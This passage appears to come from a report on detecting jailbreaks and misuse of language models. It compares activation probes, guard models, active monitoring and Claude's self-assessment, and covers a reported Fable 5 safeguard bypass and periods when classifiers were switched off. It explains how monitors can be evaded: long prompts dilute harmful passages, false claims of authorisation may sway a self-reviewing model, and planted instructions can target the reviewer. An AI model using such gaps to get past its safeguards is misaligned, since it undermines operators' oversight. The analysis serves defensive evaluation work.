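Some updates also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. After the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, which added a default system prompt, the old probes flagged 5.2 times as many of XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts. After the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, which reworded the default system prompt, they flagged 2.4 times as many. Shire and Kim can't tell how much of each increase came from the system prompt and how much from the new weights. Bakker and Louizos changed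 only the prompt format, but their probes predicted answers to trivia questions, so the effect of a new system prompt on a jailbreak probe still needs a direct test.

### Long inputs

A probe can also fail when the model stays the same but people use it differently. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then hid cyberattack requests in very long ones. They placed each request before, after or among the contents of several code repositories. Harmless prompts built similarly averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

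| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, so the gap between the selected probe and Flash is only about seven prompts. Flash Lite's result shows that text-reading detectors can also fail on long inputs.

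#### How averaging hides a short passage

A short harmful passage barely changes the mean token score of a very long prompt. If 20 harmful tokens each score 5 and the other tokens in a 900,000-token prompt each score −1, the mean is −0.9999.

Attention pooling has the same problem, but at longer prompt lengths. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 50-token request, the 20 harmful tokens get almost all the weight. In the long prompt, their combined weight is 20,000 against 899,980 for the rest, or about 2% of the total, and the weighted average is −0.87. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged no long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks, although they describe its problem as too many false alarms on long prompts.

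The selected probe avoids this because its highest ten-token window averages 5 however long the prompt is.

However, a long prompt gives the probe more chances to make a mistake. If each of 900,000 windows independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, 59% of harmless prompts would trigger one. Real windows overlap, so this is only a rough estimate, but one design that used the highest single-token scores flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

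#### The cost of training on long inputs

The alternative is to include long prompts in the training data. This worked well for the attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive, and a developer would have to repeat this training whenever a new model required a new probe. The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, had nearly the same overall error (2.64% compared with 2.38%).

Pooling doesn't make probes work in every new setting. In multi-turn attacks, the user starts with innocent questions and becomes openly malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of these attacks, compared with 14% for Flash, even though the probe's training data included some conversations of this kind. Anthropic's test on stored attacks provides little evidence about long inputs, because Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens.

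### Upkeep for guard models

A guard can stay in place when the protected model changes, but its error rates may change. A more capable model may follow a cipher that the guard can't decode, or write replies unlike any in the guard's training data. Attackers also change their methods over time, whichever detector they face.

The share of harmful replies changes too. In Bakker and Louizos's experiment, Llama Guard labelled as unsafe between 1.0% and 4.8% of the replies that three newer models gave to BeaverTails prompts. Suppose a guard catches 90% of unsafe replies and flags 1% of safe ones. If 4.8% of replies are unsafe, about 82% of its flags are correct. If only 1.0% are unsafe, that falls to about 48%, even though the guard is just as accurate on each kind of reply.

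Developers also replace guards to save compute. When Anthropic moved from guards based on Claude Haiku 3.5 to ones based on Haiku 4.5, the new second-stage guard alone cut compute to about a third of the earlier exchange classifier's. Replacing a guard can change which harms it covers as well as its error rates. Shire and Kim left successive versions of Llama Guard out of their main comparisons because Meta had changed the list of harms between releases.

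How quickly an unchanged guard gets worse is unknown. Measuring it would require running the same guard on several generations of a protected model, with new attacks against each. Anthropic's red-teaming can't settle this, because the guards changed along with most of the models they protected. Shire and Kim's largest model had nine billion parameters, and they tested detection of harmful prompts from public datasets. Their results don't show whether a probe refitted on a much larger model would catch the same new jailbreaks as the probe it replaced.

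## Records from deployed systems

People who attack a running service use whatever works, including techniques that no researcher thought to hold out for testing. The service's logs also show how rare attacks are and what harmless users normally ask, so an operator can learn from them how often a detector interrupts ordinary work, which is hard to estimate from a benchmark.

Missed attacks are much harder to count, because an operator learns of one only if something else finds it, such as a second detector, a human reviewer or an outside tip. Suppose a month's traffic contains 100 attacks. Detector A flags 60 of them, and detector B flags 50, including 40 that A also flagged. The operator knows of only 70 attacks, so A seems to catch 86% of attacks (60 of 70) when it actually catches 60%.

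The operator could estimate the total from the overlap. If the two detectors' catches were independent, the total would be 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. This estimate is still too low, because both detectors tend to catch the same obvious attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such case studies show what attackers attempt, but calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many operations went undetected. The provider's records also lack conversations from some business customers, because their agreements require it to keep no data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic began a public test in November 2026 of a system that flags misuse for these customers while their conversations stay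 in the customers' own cloud.

### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tested how well a detector keeps up as attacks change. They couldn't test on providers' traffic because of privacy restrictions, so they reconstructed ten months of 2023 traffic from public sources.

Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. The researchers collected 188 archived snapshots of the site, which contained 76 usable templates, and drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day. They weighted about half of the draws by a template's total votes, to imitate novices who copy whatever is popular, and the rest by how fast its votes were rising, to imitate experts who follow the latest trend. They put a different harmful request into each drawn template, which gave 3,000 prompts. About 900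 more came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The 19,650 harmless prompts came from WildChat.

The templates and their dates are real, but the mix of attacks is simulated. Each JailbreakChat template enters the dataset only on the day its votes peaked, so the dataset omits the period when few people knew of it. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the dataset, far more than in ordinary traffic. In the WildChat sample, the researchers found only 54, or about 0.3%. They found these by having the open model Mistral 7B answer every prompt, then reading the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation tool had flagged. Any jailbreak that failed on Mistral would have stayed in the dataset labeled harmless.

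The main detector was a guard model, Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned on the first month of labelled prompts. It received no further training, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The test did not involve the protected model, so the increase came entirely from changes in the prompts.

#### Retraining on the detector's own verdicts

Weekly retraining almost eliminated the decline. Each week, the current detector labeled the new prompts, and the researchers added those labels to the training data as if they were correct. Over the whole period, this raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 95.8% to 99.7%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with correct labels did no better.

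The researchers also tried two designs that take less computation to train. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Never retrained | Retrained weekly, correct labels | Retrained weekly, own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, whole model fine-tuned | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, frozen, with a trained classifier on top | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |
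| TinyLlama, a smaller model, fine-tuned | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |

The frozen model with a classifier on top is close to an activation probe, except that this Llama was not the model being protected. It did as well as the fully fine-tuned guard when retrained on correct labels, but retraining on its own verdicts was no better than not retraining at all. The researchers ran the lower-compute designs only once, so the drop from 96.4% to 95.6% could be noise, but the gap between 95.6% and 99.8% is less likely to be. A developer who refits a probe every week may therefore need people, or a better detector, to supply some of the labels.

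Even the fully fine-tuned guard needed enough labelled data at the start for self-labelling to work well. When the researchers gave it one week of labelled data instead of a month, self-labelling reached 97.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for correct labels. When they also retrained it only once a month, the self-labelling result fell to 95.6%.

Self-labelling depends on new jailbreaks resembling old ones closely enough for the current detector to catch most of them. Piet and colleagues also tested the retrained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset. Although the detector almost never misses the next week's jailbreaks, it caught only 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that got harmful answers. All of these prompts contained openly harmful requests, so the detector had apparently learned the wording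 of the jailbreak templates more than the harm in the requests.

### Watching what an attack does

To catch new families, Piet and colleagues built a second system, *active monitoring*, which ignores how a prompt looks and tests what it does. It works in three steps:

1. A moderation tool checks the protected model's reply, and the system continues only if the reply is harmful.
2. A language model separates the jailbreak template from the harmful request inside it.
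3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to Mistral. It flags the original prompt if the replies contain at least five kinds of harm.

The third step separates reusable jailbreaks from other prompts that happened to get a harmful reply. If the template didn't cause the harmful reply, Mistral should refuse most of the new requests. If the original prompt was a long story written for one purpose, Mistral tends to ignore the new request and continue the story, so all ten replies contain the same kind of harm.

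Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output and 81.5% of all jailbreaks, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks but much better on unfamiliar ones, where it caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It also caught three quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed.

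The 95.9% is probably higher than the share of harmful exchanges the system would find in real traffic. The same moderation tool seems to have both labeled replies as harmful and chosen which prompts passed the first step, so a harmful reply the tool missed would not count as a miss. An attacker who had the model answer in code might evade that step every time. The system also looks only for reusable templates, and it can't stop the first harmful reply because it needs that reply to begin. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to show human analysts new attacks, so they could add examples to the main detector's training data.

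### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic has a monitor that also runs after the reply but uses the protected model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It adds one sentence of explanation.

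This resembles Anthropic's suffix probe, which also adds a question after the text, but it uses Claude's written answer instead of a score from Claude's activations. It takes little extra compute because the intermediate results for the conversation are already in memory and only the instruction and a few words of output are new.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated high-priority. The false-positive rate was 1%, which is manageable for a queue sorted by priority but too high for a system that blocks users.

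#### A yardstick that is another classifier

The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain real misuse. The stronger classifier flags 800 of them, and self-assessment flags 624 of those 800, or 78%. The true detection rate of self-assessment could then be anywhere from 62.4%, if it finds none of the 200 that the classifier missed, to 82.4%, if it finds all of them. Any of those 200 that it did find would presumably count as false positives unless a person corrected the labels.

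Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers. This is good evidence that self-assessment improves detection in practice, but it doesn't show what share of misuse the combined system still misses.

#### Could a jailbreak sway the assessment?

When Claude assesses a conversation, the jailbreak is still in its context. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that asking the same model to review the exchange assumes that reflection will break the attacker's framing. A small, separate moderation model may reason less well, but in O'Shei's view it is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model. That isolation is only partial, because the moderation model also has to read the attacker's text.

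The risk probably depends on the kind of jailbreak. If an attacker splits a request into innocent-looking fragments, the finished answer may make the purpose obvious, so assessing the conversation afterwards could be easier than deciding whether to answer. A false claim of authority is more worrying, because if Claude believes a user has permission to attack a network, it may consider the conversation legitimate both when it answers and when it reviews the answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. An attacker who knows about the review could also put instructions for the reviewer in the prompt.

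In Google's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised about 80% of the disguised narratives when asked directly, which gives some reason for optimism. But Flash classified the prompts on their own, rather than reviewing a conversation in which it had already helped.

A better test would compare how well self-assessment works on harmful conversations where Claude complied and on those where it refused. Karne found that every detector tested on Gemma 4 caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it complied with. If most of the misuse in Anthropic's comparison consisted of refused requests, the 78% would be weak evidence of how self-assessment performs on successful jailbreaks. Each assessment records whether Claude refused, so Anthropic could sort the conversations this way. Anthropic would then need people or an unrelated model to label the conversations.

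### The Fable 5 bypass

Developers learn of some misses from outside reports. One such miss, a jailbreak, led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

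Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block this behaviour, and access returned on 1 July. The company reports that the safeguards now block the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. The system sends blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Its classifiers also deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". A jailbreak that only gets these requests through gives an attacker little of value. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down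 public model we've ever seen*, Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than any other leading model's, even before the new classifier.

#### A patch and a general defence

The 99% figure measures how well Anthropic patched a known attack. The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts behind it, but no number of attempts with one technique would show how the classifier handles another. Piet and colleagues' retrained detector did even better on familiar jailbreaks, yet it missed most of the GCG and AutoDAN prompts.

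The patch may still help against some new attacks. Anthropic aimed the classifier at a behaviour, so it could detect the same behaviour when a new prompt hides it differently. The extra false alarms suggest that it reacts to more than the reported prompts. But those alarms came from ordinary programming work, so they don't show that the next jailbreak would also trigger the classifier.

Anthropic could test this by keeping an unchanged copy of the July classifier and running it on techniques reported later. When it announced the redeployment, it also announced a programme to collect such reports. It would also need to report the false-positive rate, because a classifier that blocked every security question would stop the next cybersecurity jailbreak.

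The case includes no comparison of guard models and probes. Anthropic describes the classifiers as "smaller automated AI systems" and doesn't say whether any of them reads Fable 5's activations.

### Which detectors run, and when they don't

Both activation probes and guard models have been deployed. Anthropic describes its real-time detectors as a set of prompted or fine-tuned Claude models, several of which can run at once, each detecting a different kind of harm. Anthropic also scored real traffic with a probe in a shadow deployment, but measured only how much the system flagged, not how many attacks it missed. Google's study of Gemini probes informed the probes that Google deployed.

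Protection also depends on which version of a model people use. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it to a small number of trusted partners.

A detector can also fail because it is turned off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so someone checking only the flags would have seen no misuse, even if there had been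 some.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message that people had sent during this period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 would have detected any misuse. Even if staff read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, the true share of harmful exchanges could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges.

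People outside the detection system also found important failures. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key giving access to models outside their assigned work. They could use one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks without classifiers that block biological misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) concludes from the August report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.
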